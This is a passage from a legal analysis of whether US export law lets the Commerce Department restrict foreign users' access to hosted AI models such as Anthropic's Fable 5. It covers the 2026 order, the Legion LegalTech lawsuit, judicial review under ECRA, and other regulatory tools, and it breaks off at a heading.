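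Now suppose the student opens an account to use Fable 5 instead. He gets no copy of the model to take apart, and he can only infer how it works from its answers. If a company releases nothing when it gives him an entire program he could reverse engineer, it is hard to see what Anthropic releases when Fable 5 answers his questions.

The exclusion does not cover users abroad, so critics need the 2014 opinion for them. The two arguments work well together, but they come from different texts, so Commerce could lose on one and win on the other.

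Commerce can reply that object code is exempt because the drafters exempted it by name, and they wrote no such exemption for AI models. In another section of the EAR, on sharing passwords and keys, BIS specifies that a release of software includes object code. The exclusion may therefore be a practical choice about one kind of file rather than part of a wider principle about reverse engineering. The comparison may also exempt too much. Model weights look more like object code than source code, since people can hardly read them. If the exclusion covered them, Anthropic could give the weights themselves to a foreign employee in San Francisco without a license. Harvard Law Review does not go that far, and considers access to the weights probably a release of technology.

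Distillation is a harder case for the critics, because a laboratory that has collected millions of answers and trained a copy has more than potential access. But BIS wrote in the 2016 rule that when a hacker breaks into a database, the hacker causes the release, not the unwitting victim. The owner is liable only if it conspired with the hacker or knew that the violation was coming. By the same reasoning, a foreign laboratory that distills Fable 5 through false accounts would cause any release. Anthropic's position would be weaker if it kept serving an account that it knew belonged to a distiller, and its public warnings about distillation could make it harder to claim ignorance.

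### The exception for published information

Technology and software fall outside the EAR once they are "published", which section 734.7 defines as available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Harvard Law Review calls this a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the regulations. Fable 5 seems at first to qualify, because Anthropic released it to the general public and the section lists subscriptions open to any individual as a form of publication.

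A magazine subscriber gets the magazine, but Fable 5's subscribers get only answers, while Anthropic keeps the weights. The section's test is whether the public can obtain the software or technology, and for a closed model the public plainly can't. The argument is even weaker for Mythos 5, since only vetted partners could use it.

The exception also conflicts with the critics' main argument, because if customers do not receive the model by using it, Anthropic has not published it by letting them use it. A lawyer could still plead the exception as a fallback. If the court accepted that access delivers the model, the lawyer could argue that Anthropic delivered Fable 5 to the whole public on June 9, three days before the order. But customers could not pass on a copy, so the exception's words about further dissemination would still be hard to satisfy.

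Open-weight models, whose developers post the weights for anyone to download, fit the exception far better. In 2016 one commenter noted that the definition seemed to let a company remove controlled technology from the EAR by publishing it, and another warned of intentional abuse. BIS confirmed that published technology is not subject to the EAR. This is awkward for AI policy because a developer that keeps a model behind safeguards remains subject to the regulations, while one that publishes its weights may escape them. BIS can narrow the exception, however. It still controls some encryption software after publication, along with computer files for manufacturing firearms, and it could add model weights.

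Section 734.7 is more useful against the output theory. If Fable 5 describes a software flaw that researchers have already published, its answer contains published information, and Anthropic needs no license to send it. Anthropic said that most of what the Amazon researchers found was already known. The section would not protect an exploit that nobody had written before.

### What the House bill implies

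On January 12, 2026, five months before the order, the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce require licenses when foreign persons use controlled items over a network. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Rozenshtein writes that the House thought the bill necessary because export controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American software as a service. Mayer Brown draws the same inference, and Baker McKenzie describes the bill as an express expansion of BIS's authority.

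Dave McCormick, one of the bill's Senate sponsors, agrees with them. In a statement quoted by Latham & Watkins, he said that foreign actors can train AI models on chips under American jurisdiction and that BIS "has no authority to require a license". He was talking about rented chips, but hosted models raise the same legal problem, since the customer uses a machine without ever receiving it.

Legislators also pass bills to settle doubts, and not everyone who backed this one said it would create a new power. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that it "makes it clear" that cloud computing is subject to export control law. Commerce could quote him to argue that the bill would only confirm what ECRA already allows.

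Its better reply is that none of these people wrote ECRA. The House in 2026 cannot establish what Congress meant in 2018, and a bill that has passed only one chamber is not law. In *United States v. Price* (1960), the Supreme Court called the views of a later Congress "a hazardous basis" for working out what an earlier one intended. And members probably believed that BIS lacked the power because BIS had been telling companies so since 2009, in which case the bill adds little to the evidence from the advisory opinions.

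Critics have a stronger argument about congressional intent in the timing of ECRA itself, because it concerns the Congress that enacted the law. By 2018 BIS had published its three opinions and its 2016 definitions. Congress then wrote a statutory definition of "export" that closely follows BIS's own, even mentioning source code but not object code, and added nothing about remote access. A court could conclude that Congress accepted the existing meaning. This is still an inference from silence, and few members are likely to have read BIS's letters to cloud companies.

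### Whether Commerce may change its reading

Commerce might concede all this history and say that it has changed its mind, and the EAR offer some support for that position. Under section 734.1, the definitions do "not define the scope of legal authority to regulate exports" and describe only how much of that authority BIS has used so far. Commerce could therefore treat the cloud opinions as a choice not to use its full authority, which it was free to reverse. Each opinion also answers one inquiry on particular facts, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations.

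Another clause, in section 734.3, tells companies not to rely on advisory opinions as determinations that an item is "subject to the EAR". The clause is of limited help to Commerce because BIS used its cloud opinions to say that a service was not subject to the EAR (2009) and that there was no export of software (2014).

Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), an agency may change its position, but it ordinarily has to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, with a fuller explanation where people have relied on the old position. ECRA's exemptions may keep a court from enforcing that duty against BIS directly, but the explanation would still matter. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means, and they give more weight to a reading an agency has held consistently. Commerce would be asking them to prefer a reading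 it first adopted in June 2026, in a letter that did not mention the old one.

Commerce would have the most trouble explaining the 2014 opinion. It could argue that a frontier model, unlike Photoshop, can write new technical information for the user. That difference is real, but it supports a license for certain answers, which is the output theory again. Commerce could also argue that Mythos 5 is more dangerous than encryption software. Danger is a good reason to want a license requirement, but it does not change what the customer receives. If remote use of a dangerous program is an export, so is remote use of a harmless one, and Commerce would have to explain to every company that relied on the opinions why that company's service was not now an export.

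Commerce can point to guidance that BIS issued in 2025. According to Baker McKenzie, BIS warned that giving customers access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a license if the work might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in countries such as China. But that guidance relied on what the customer would do with the chips, so BIS did not have to claim that the access was an export.

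It would also have to explain why BIS used a letter to one company in 2026 to change what counts as an export at all. In 2016, several commenters had asked BIS to clarify "permanent residency", a term that helps decide which country a deemed export goes to. BIS declined because the change would be a "novel proposal" on which the public should first have a chance to comment.

The argument from unused authority creates a further problem for one of the two provisions Lutnick cited. The military-intelligence clause lets BIS require a license for "specific exports", and the clause is part of the EAR, which uses BIS's 2016 definition of "export". If BIS has left part of its statutory power unused, it can amend that definition, but a letter under the clause cannot require a license for something the definition leaves out. Commerce would have to rely on ECRA's section on emerging technologies. There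 it could argue from the statute's broader wording, but it would still have to show that the technology had been identified first.

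## Whether a court would decide, and on what ground

These arguments matter in practice only if a court hears them. Commerce can often prevent that by lifting the order, which ends the lawsuit before a judge rules. In the only known suit over the June order, Commerce lifted the order within a week. Even if an order stays in force, ECRA removes most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency.

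### The Legion suit

Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose, sells software that lawyers use to draft documents and manage cases. The software depends on Anthropic's models. Some of Legion's developers are Canadians who work from Canada, and under Lutnick's letter Anthropic needed a license to serve them.

Legion sued the federal government in Washington on June 23. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), its complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because AI was developing too fast for a company to catch up after a suspension. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the order during the case. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that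 the government had gone beyond what ECRA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) allow. The APA is the general law on how federal agencies act and how courts review them.

To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff has to show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably fix. Legion could easily show an injury, since it had lost the use of Fable 5, which it had a contractual right to use. Causation was a little harder to show. The order let Americans keep using the model, but Anthropic shut everyone off, so the government could have blamed Anthropic for the loss of access by Legion's American staff.

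That defense would probably have failed. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court let plaintiffs rely on how other people would predictably respond to a government decision, and a company that cannot check nationality will predictably cut off everyone. The defense also doesn't apply to the Canadian developers, whom the order covered directly. Anthropic promptly returned Fable 5 after the withdrawal, which suggests that a ruling would have helped.

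Legion asked a judge to set aside an order, but Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls a week after it sued, so by July there was no order to set aside. Legion dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said that the case "was never just about Legion" and concerned whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". But federal courts decide disputes between parties and do not give general advice. When a plaintiff already has what it asked for, the case is usually moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer change anything for the parties.

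### How lifting a restriction ends a case

Exporters have run into this before. In *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), an arms company sued the State Department over a policy of denying the company's applications for export licenses. The case reached the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that would have heard any appeal in Legion's case. While the appeal was pending, State wrote to the company that it would end the policy in fourteen days and go back to deciding each application on its merits. The court dismissed the appeal four weeks after that letter.

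The company still wanted a ruling on whether the APA applies to license denials under the arms export law, but the court declined to decide because there was no longer a dispute. It also vacated the lower court's opinion, so the litigation left no precedent for later exporters.

The litigation over 3-D-printed guns lasted much longer, and the State Department twice avoided a final ruling. Defense Distributed, a Texas group, posted files in 2012 that let people print working plastic firearms. State told the group the next year that it might have exported controlled technical data. The group sued in 2015, failed to get a preliminary injunction, and settled in 2018. A second suit continued until 2023, when the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed the claims against the rules as moot in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*. By then State had transferred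 control of such files to Commerce, which still restricted their export but was not a party to the suit.

Under the voluntary cessation doctrine, a court may keep a case after the defendant stops the challenged conduct if the defendant could easily start again. The Texas court found the doctrine did not apply, because State had been working on the transfer since 2015 and had published its rule ten months before the plaintiffs added it to the suit. The court also followed earlier cases in presuming that government officials act in good faith.

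Legion would have had a better argument than either of these plaintiffs. Lutnick ended the controls by letter a week after Legion sued, and he could have imposed them again just as quickly. Two weeks later, Kessler reminded companies of the "tools" BIS still had. The Supreme Court has also become less trusting of the government's promises in such cases. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and promised not to relist him based on the information it then had. The justices unanimously let his suit continue because the promise did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things in future.

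Legion could also have invoked an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". It covers government actions that end before a court can finish reviewing them, if the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face another. Eighteen days is certainly too short for a court to finish. It is less certain that Legion would face another restriction, since Commerce would have to restrict another model that Legion uses. A judge could have ruled either way on the exception, and a small company with its service restored had little reason to pay for more litigation.

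A laboratory might seek a ruling without waiting for another order, but a court could find the request premature, as the court did in *Defense Distributed*. The plaintiffs there said that State still controlled files for fully automatic weapons, but they had never asked State for a determination. A laboratory would probably first have to ask BIS whether serving foreign users requires a license. BIS could answer that it does not, or take a long time to reply.

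### Why a laboratory might not sue

Anthropic had more at stake than Legion but did not join the case. When reporters asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement in which it said it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter.

Anthropic was willing to sue the government in another dispute. In February 2026 the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, and Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company on August 27. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that on September 25 a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company in its separate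 and narrower case, finding that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security. Neither ruling concerns export law, but the second comes from the court that has decided the main cases on ECRA.

Lin ruled more than five months after Anthropic sued, while talks with Commerce got the order lifted in eighteen days. Courts can suspend an order before they decide a case, but a judge would have had no obvious way to write a list of approved organizations, as Lutnick did in his second letter. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have disliked having its best product off the market for months.

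The company had also made its own case harder. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* points out that Amodei had written, earlier in June, that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks in areas including cybersecurity. Government lawyers would have quoted him, even though he attached conditions, including protection against arbitrary decisions, and his wish for a new power is not evidence that the government already has it.

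A company that settles may also give up the right to contest the settlement in court, as the courier FedEx did when it settled two sets of export charges with BIS. Commerce also benefits when cases end without a ruling, because a doubtful legal theory is more useful as a threat while no judge has rejected it.

### The review that ECRA leaves

Suppose Commerce issues another order and keeps it in force, and a laboratory sues. Against most agencies, the laboratory would rely on the APA, under which a court decides what the statute means, checks whether the agency had evidence, and can set aside a decision that is arbitrary or poorly explained.

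Congress exempted "the functions exercised under" ECRA from the APA's sections on judicial review. In Civic Source's text, the exemption is in section 4821(a), which also frees BIS from the general law on rulemaking. The exemption from judicial review has two exceptions, for civil penalties and for the separate rules on foreign boycotts, but neither helps a company that wants to challenge an is-informed letter.

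FedEx tested the remaining grounds for a challenge in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). BIS had accused the company of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts to recipients in France and Pakistan who were on a restricted list. BIS alleged that FedEx's screening software missed them because it flagged a recipient only when the name matched the list exactly. FedEx paid $500,000 and later sued, arguing that Commerce could not punish a carrier for aiding violations it did not know about. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim.

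The court agreed that plaintiffs can still seek ultra vires review (Latin for "beyond the powers"), which is older than the APA. But the plaintiff has to show that the agency plainly exceeded its power and broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. An ordinary misreading of the law is not enough. The court added that judges should defer even more than usual to the executive on foreign policy and national security.

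FedEx tried to avoid the standard by arguing, in a footnote, that an agency acting beyond its powers is not exercising a "function" under ECRA, so the ban on APA suits does not apply. The court thought this only restated FedEx's main claim, and held that FedEx had forfeited the argument anyway. A laboratory could argue more carefully that ECRA's functions concern exports, and that regulating a service that exports nothing is not one of them. The court would probably find this circular too, but it would have to discuss what "functions" means.

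Eleven days later the same court, the D.C. Circuit, decided *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). Changji Esquel runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, in western China. Commerce had accused it of using forced labor and put it on the Entity List, which bars listed foreign parties from receiving most American exports. The company denied using forced labor and argued that ECRA's provision on the list refers to threats such as weapons and terrorism and does not mention human rights. In response, the court relied on a catch-all clause that lets the Secretary "undertake any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter" unless some law prohibits it.

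### What these cases would do to a challenge

A plaintiff attacking the access theory would have to identify a clear statutory limit that the theory crosses. No sentence in ECRA forbids Commerce to treat use of a hosted model as an export, so the plaintiff would have to argue that ECRA's definition excludes whatever it does not mention. In *Changji Esquel*, the court called that kind of inference "a feeble helper" even in ordinary cases against agencies, and weaker still under ultra vires review.

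Commerce would surely cite the catch-all clause as well. The plaintiff could respond that nobody in *Changji Esquel* doubted that sending goods to the mill was an export. The parties disagreed only about whether forced labor was a permitted reason to restrict it. A power to take further steps to carry out an export law does not obviously include a power to decide that something new is an export. That distinction seems right, but the plaintiff must show that Commerce's error is plain, and the definition's open-ended wording makes that difficult.

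Much of the critics' best evidence would carry little weight. The three cloud opinions and the definition of "release" are BIS's own work, and the D.C. Circuit doubted in *Changji Esquel* that an agency acts ultra vires by breaking its own regulations. It did not decide the point because the company's claim failed anyway. The court also gave no weight to a bill, passed in different versions by both houses, that would have added human rights to the provision on the Entity List. It said that Congress might pass such a bill just to settle an argument, and that a bill that is not yet law cannot create a clear command. For the same reasons, the Remote Access Security Act would carry no more weight.

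A judge would not examine the jailbreak either. The D.C. Circuit said that a court conducting ultra vires review has no occasion to "flyspeck" an agency's factual findings or its explanation, so it would not matter that Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit. Forecast International gives two reasons to think the order was vulnerable: Commerce had no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous, and the administration had only just ordered officials to develop one. Both complaints are sensible, but they amount to a claim that Commerce acted arbitrarily, and ECRA bars courts from reviewing that claim.

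One sentence in the FedEx decision might help a plaintiff. The court mentioned its earlier holding that an agency facing an ultra vires claim must defend its action on the reasons it gave at the time. Lutnick's first letter did not explain how using a model exports it, so a plaintiff could object if government lawyers first raised the access theory in their briefs. It is hard to say how a court would reconcile that holding with the refusal to examine explanations, and at best the objection would force Commerce to write a new letter that explains its reasoning better.

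The plaintiff's strongest claim would probably be that Commerce used ECRA's section on emerging technologies without first identifying the technology, a step the section requires. This claim wouldn't depend on the meaning of "export", and if Commerce skipped that step, it looks much more like a violation than adopting a disputed definition does. But the plaintiff would also have to defeat Commerce's reliance on the military-intelligence clause.

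The Supreme Court has since endorsed this narrow approach. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), Texas and a local landowner challenged a license for storing nuclear waste, and said that they could bring an ultra vires claim although they had no right to sue under the ordinary statute. The Court held, by six votes to three, that they had merely presented a routine argument about statutory authority as an ultra vires claim. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses* notes that the justices called such a claim a "Hail Mary pass", a losing football team's long throw in the last seconds. The Supreme Court's ruling binds judges wherever a laboratory sues, including in California, where Anthropic brought one of its cases against the Pentagon and where the D.C. Circuit's rulings are not binding.

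A court could also decide the question in a criminal case, because section 4821 does not prevent a defendant from arguing that the conduct was lawful. If Anthropic had kept serving foreign users and been charged with exporting without a license, prosecutors would have had to prove an export, and the judge would have had to say what "export" means. Few companies would be sure enough of the argument from object code to take that risk, since a willful violation of ECRA carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to twenty years in prison.

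### Loper Bright and the tariff ruling

*Loper Bright*'s rule that judges interpret statutes for themselves would help Anthropic more in such a prosecution than in a suit it brought itself. The Supreme Court based that decision on section 706 of the APA, which says that the reviewing court "shall decide all relevant questions of law". Section 706 is one of the sections that ECRA makes inapplicable.

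In 2022 the D.C. Circuit described ultra vires review as harder on challengers than *Chevron*, the doctrine of deference that *Loper Bright* later ended. The ultra vires standard remains, so a company challenging BIS still has to show a plain violation, even though judges now interpret the law independently in challenges to most other agencies.

A laboratory could reply that *Loper Bright* also relied on the older principle that judges say what the law means. On that view, a court should first determine the best reading of "export" itself, then ask whether Commerce went far enough beyond that reading to lose. This argument is reasonable and might persuade some judges. But the Supreme Court decided the nuclear waste case a year after *Loper Bright* and did not loosen the standard.

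The Supreme Court's tariff decision is more encouraging for challengers, up to a point. President Trump had used IEEPA to tax imports from nearly every country. In February 2026, the Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act gives the President no power to impose tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are sixteen words apart in the statute, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that they "cannot bear such weight". So the Court was willing to read a national security statute closely and rule against the President on a policy that mattered greatly to him.

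Three of the six justices in the majority also applied the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. They thought it significant that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in nearly fifty years. They saw no exception to the doctrine for emergencies, and none for foreign affairs, at least for tariffs. Anthropic could make a similar argument against the access theory, which Commerce had never asserted before June 2026 and which could reach every American company that serves foreign users online. But the other three justices in the majority thought the doctrine unnecessary, so this part of the opinion does not bind lower courts.

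All six agreed that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress and that IEEPA does not mention tariffs or duties. Those points have less to do with Fable 5, because ECRA plainly lets Commerce control exports and a license requirement is not a tax. The dispute over hosted models is about how far Commerce's power extends, so a challenger would have a harder case than the tariff challengers did.

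The tariff plaintiffs could also get into court more easily. The successful case began in the Court of International Trade, which has exclusive jurisdiction over tariff suits against the government. Two small businesses had sued in federal district court in Washington and won an injunction. The Supreme Court agreed with them about the law but ordered their case dismissed because they had sued in the wrong court. Export control cases have no specialized court, and a plaintiff must show that section 4821 does not bar the suit.

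### Constitutional claims

The limits on ultra vires review do not apply to a claim that the order violated the Constitution. The Supreme Court has long required Congress to speak very clearly before it will read a statute as barring such claims from court, and ECRA mentions only the APA. FedEx argued in the district court that punishing it without fault denied it due process. The court considered the claim and rejected it, requiring only a rational reason for the policy. FedEx did not appeal that part of the ruling.

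Anthropic could have argued that Commerce gave it no warning or chance to respond, that the order restricted speech (a question with its own body of law), or that the order was retaliation. In the Pentagon case, Lin found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticizing the government and had no real reason to think it would sabotage its models. Retaliation would be harder to prove for the June order, because officials had received a specific report about Fable 5 and were reportedly angry that Anthropic refused to take the model down. Lin could also examine the Pentagon's reasons in detail, while Commerce would resist any inquiry into its own.

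### What each ruling would leave to repair

A court could therefore rule in several different ways, and most of them would not settle whether access is an export.

| Ruling | What it would settle about access | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal because the case is moot or the plaintiff lacks standing | Nothing | Commerce has nothing to repair. A new plaintiff would have to start again. |
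| Commerce did not plainly exceed its power | The order stands, but the access theory may still be wrong | Commerce has nothing to repair. Congress could narrow ECRA. |
| Commerce cited the wrong provision | Nothing beyond that order | Commerce, by reissuing the letter under another provision |
| Access is not a "release" under the EAR | BIS's present rules do not cover it | Commerce, by amending the rules |
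| Access is not an "export" under ECRA | The statute does not cover it | Only Congress, by changing the statute |
| The order violates the Constitution | It depends on the defect | Commerce could supply a missing procedure. A new statute may not cure a violation of free speech. |

Citing the wrong provision is the easiest defect for Commerce to fix. If a judge held that Commerce had skipped the process for emerging technologies, Lutnick could send a new letter the same day, relying only on the military-intelligence clause. Anthropic would still be unable to serve its foreign users, despite having won its case.

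Amending the EAR takes longer, but not necessarily much longer, because BIS can usually skip public comment. Thompson Hine's *BIS Amends EAR to Explicitly Include Protection of Human Rights* (2023) describes how BIS, after winning *Changji Esquel*, wrote its position on human rights directly into the Entity List regulation. BIS could likewise add a line to the definition of "export" to cover letting a foreign person use a hosted model. To cover users abroad, it would have to change more than the word "release", which matters mainly for foreigners inside the United States. A laboratory could then sue again, but it could no longer rely on the wording of the old rule.

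Only a ruling on ECRA itself would leave Commerce unable to respond by rewriting its rules, because an agency can change its own definitions but not those in a statute. If a court held that letting someone use a hosted model is not an "export" under Congress's definition, Commerce could not use a letter or regulation under ECRA to require a license for access alone. The government would have to appeal, use another law, or ask Congress for the authority. A ruling that the order violated free speech might be worse for the government, because Congress might not be able to fix the problem either.

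A ruling on the definition of "export" would force Congress to act, but it is among the hardest to get. A plaintiff suing Commerce under ECRA has to show a plain violation, and the violation is least plain on that definition. Judges generally prefer the narrowest ground that decides a case, and Anthropic's lawyers would gladly accept a win on another provision if it put Fable 5 back online. Commerce could therefore lose more than once without Congress having to legislate.

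A win for Commerce could mislead in the other direction. Under ultra vires review, the government wins unless its reading is outrageous, so a win would not establish that the access theory is correct. Officials would no doubt describe the ruling as approval of the theory, and Congress might believe them. But a company later prosecuted for serving foreign users could still argue that the theory was wrong, and the judge in that case would have to decide whether it was.

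## If a court rejects the theory: what the executive could still do

Suppose the D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court holds that a foreign customer who queries a hosted model does not receive an export under ECRA. Commerce could not then repeat the June order, and amending the EAR would not help. (A loss before a single district judge would hurt less. Under *Trump v. CASA* (2025), an injunction ordinarily protects only the parties who sued, so Commerce could keep sending letters to other laboratories while it appealed.)

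A ruling that access to a hosted model is not an export would cover only access. Weights, chips, and answers that contain working exploit code can still be exported. Several other laws do not depend on exports.

The closest substitute for the June order would be another letter, this time restricting the model's answers. Under the output theory, Commerce could tell Anthropic that it needs a license before Fable 5 sends a foreign person exploit code for certain kinds of software. The letter could take effect within hours, and the Canadian could still use the model to translate menus. But Commerce would have to name the technology, which Lutnick did not do in June, and show that the answers contain it. Officials would also be tempted to revive the preventive argument for cutting off every foreign user, but a court that had just rejected the access theory would probably see that as the same ban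 with a new justification.

### Controls on model weights

The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule controlled model weights under ECCN 4E091. According to the law firm King & Spalding, this entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and a developer needed a license to send the weights anywhere in the world. The rule also covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. The "E" marks an entry for technology, so BIS had treated weights as technology rather than object code, a distinction that matters for foreign employees in the United States.

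In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the weights valuable because the rest of a model is easier to get. Developers often publish the basic design, or a rival can work it out with much less effort than training new weights. BIS wanted copies of the best models stored abroad only under strict security, but it expected American developers to keep some there so that they could offer "high quality services to validated foreign customers". BIS evidently assumed that foreigners would go on using hosted models, and it regulated where the weights were stored.

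No company ever had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, because Commerce announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, that it would not enforce it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded that the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury took that decision to mean that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. So when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, the regulations still contained an entry for model weights. Reviving a rule that his own department had denounced would have looked odd, and it would not have stopped anyone from querying Fable 5. BIS removed the entry on November 19.

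BIS could restore the control list entry. A new entry could take effect on the day of publication, though officials would first need weeks or months to agree on a threshold. A threshold based on the number of training operations is easy to state but goes out of date as developers learn to train more capable models with less computing.

The EAR have a temporary series of entries, 0Y521, for urgent cases involving items that BIS has not yet classified. Commerce needs the Defense and State departments to agree to an entry, which lapses after a year unless BIS extends it. In January 2020, BIS used the series to control software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images. That control took effect on publication and applied to every country except Canada. BIS could act even faster by sending an is-informed letter about model weights.

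All of these would restrict the transfer of a model, but none would stop users from querying it. Thieves would ignore a license requirement, so these measures would help against theft only indirectly, by letting Commerce require good security before a company puts a copy overseas.

Commerce could gain some control over queries by attaching conditions to export licenses. In a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, it required the recipient to screen customers and prevent remote access by unauthorized parties. It could require the same of a laboratory seeking a license to keep its model weights in Frankfurt, for example. The laboratory could avoid the condition by serving German customers from Virginia, but its answers might be slower and it might lose customers who need their data to stay in Europe.

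A condition of this kind would probably survive a legal challenge, because the weights themselves leave the country. But a court might object if Commerce demanded control over all of a laboratory's foreign customers in return for permission to store one copy abroad.

### The November 2026 chip rule

BIS added 15 C.F.R. § 744.24 on the day it deleted the weights entry. The section restricts some remote computing without treating access as an export. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) presents the control as "a logical extension" of existing limits on selling chips to Chinese companies.

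Suppose an American company wants to sell several thousand advanced processors to a data center in Norway. Under § 744.24 it has to work through these questions:

1. Are the chips of a controlled type? The rule covers the advanced processors used for AI and the servers that contain them.
2. Does the seller have "knowledge" of how the data center will use them? As elsewhere in the EAR, awareness of a high probability is enough.
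3. Will the data center provide a significant amount of computing power to a restricted customer? The threshold is an aggregate "total processing performance" of 12,000,000.
4. Does that customer, or its ultimate parent, have its headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China?

If the answer to every question is yes, the seller needs a license, and BIS decides each application on its merits.

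Total processing performance is roughly a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. That is far more than an ordinary business rents, but much less than a leading laboratory uses to train a model. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads over a network. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them.

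The Norwegian operator must also get a license if it takes on a large Chinese tenant two years after the sale, even though the chips have not moved. BIS can require this because ECRA covers an "in-country transfer", which it defines as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country.

But if the same Chinese company rents processors that never left Virginia over the internet, nobody has exported them, and a change of user inside the United States is not an in-country transfer under ECRA. Fable 5 on an American server is outside the rule for the same reason. If Anthropic ran the model in Norway, a very large API customer with a Chinese parent might count as receiving "direct or indirect access" to significant computing power, but an individual subscriber would use far fewer than 760 processors.

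The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that the rule narrows the position BIS took in its cloud opinions but does not entirely overturn it. That seems right, since a data center may still sell computing as a service but may not be able to use controlled American chips to sell large amounts of it to Chinese companies.

The rule's treatment of existing arrangements is its weakest part legally. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. An operator could argue that it has transferred nothing since the rule appeared, and that a tenant who only connects remotely is not the chip's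 end user. But few operators would risk making that argument, because they will want the next generation of American chips and BIS can refuse to license them.

The rule took effect on publication, with 60 days for public comment afterward, but writing it took much longer. Commerce had promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule eighteen months earlier, in May 2025, and BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. BIS moves faster when it is only restating a requirement. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes guidance that BIS issued on Sunday, May 31, to confirm that a 2023 rule on chips still applied to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

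Commerce could write a similar rule aimed at models, requiring a license for chips going to an overseas data center that will run a named class of model for certain customers. This approach would be slow, and laboratories could again serve those customers from the United States.

### Services to foreign militaries and intelligence agencies

ECRA also lets the government control some of what Americans do, whether or not they export anything. Section 4812(a)(2) covers the activities of "United States persons, wherever located" that relate to specific weapons programs or to foreign military, security or intelligence services. A ruling about the word "export" would leave this power intact. Anthropic is a US person because it was formed under American law.

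BIS exercises this power through 15 C.F.R. § 744.6. A US person needs a license to "support" the development or production of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, or to support military-intelligence users in the countries named in the clause Lutnick cited. Support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may help. If Anthropic knew that an account belonged to Russian military intelligence, answering its prompts would be such a service, even if every answer contained only published information. BIS's 2025 warning about training AI models for such users drew on the same idea.

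Under the section's version of the is-informed letter, BIS can notify a US person that it needs a license because an activity "could involve" prohibited support, even if the company does not know of any particular spy.

BIS has used that wording broadly before. In October 2022 it told US persons that they needed a license to help make certain advanced chips at factories in China, because the work could contribute to weapons or military intelligence. ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. Most of those employees were presumably not helping to build weapons, but BIS decided it could not separate the dangerous work from the rest.

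By analogy, Commerce could tell a laboratory that it needs a license to serve any company with a Chinese parent. The laboratory would have trouble challenging this requirement, because ECRA still limits the challenge to ultra vires review. This is probably the strongest tool Commerce would have left for keeping hosted models from adversaries.

Extending it to everyone else would be much harder. Congress wrote of "specific" weapons and services, and a hospital in Toronto is neither. Commerce could instead cite the risk of diversion, but that reasoning would let it require a license for any American service to any foreigner. A judge who had just enforced the limits of "export" might well enforce these limits too.

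BIS's regulation has also been narrower than the statute. In December 2022, Congress extended the statute to foreign security services and nonmilitary intelligence agencies, and in July 2024, BIS proposed extending its rules to more of them. To reach a civilian intelligence agency, Commerce would need a regulation that covers it or would have to rely on the statute directly.

### Emergency economic powers

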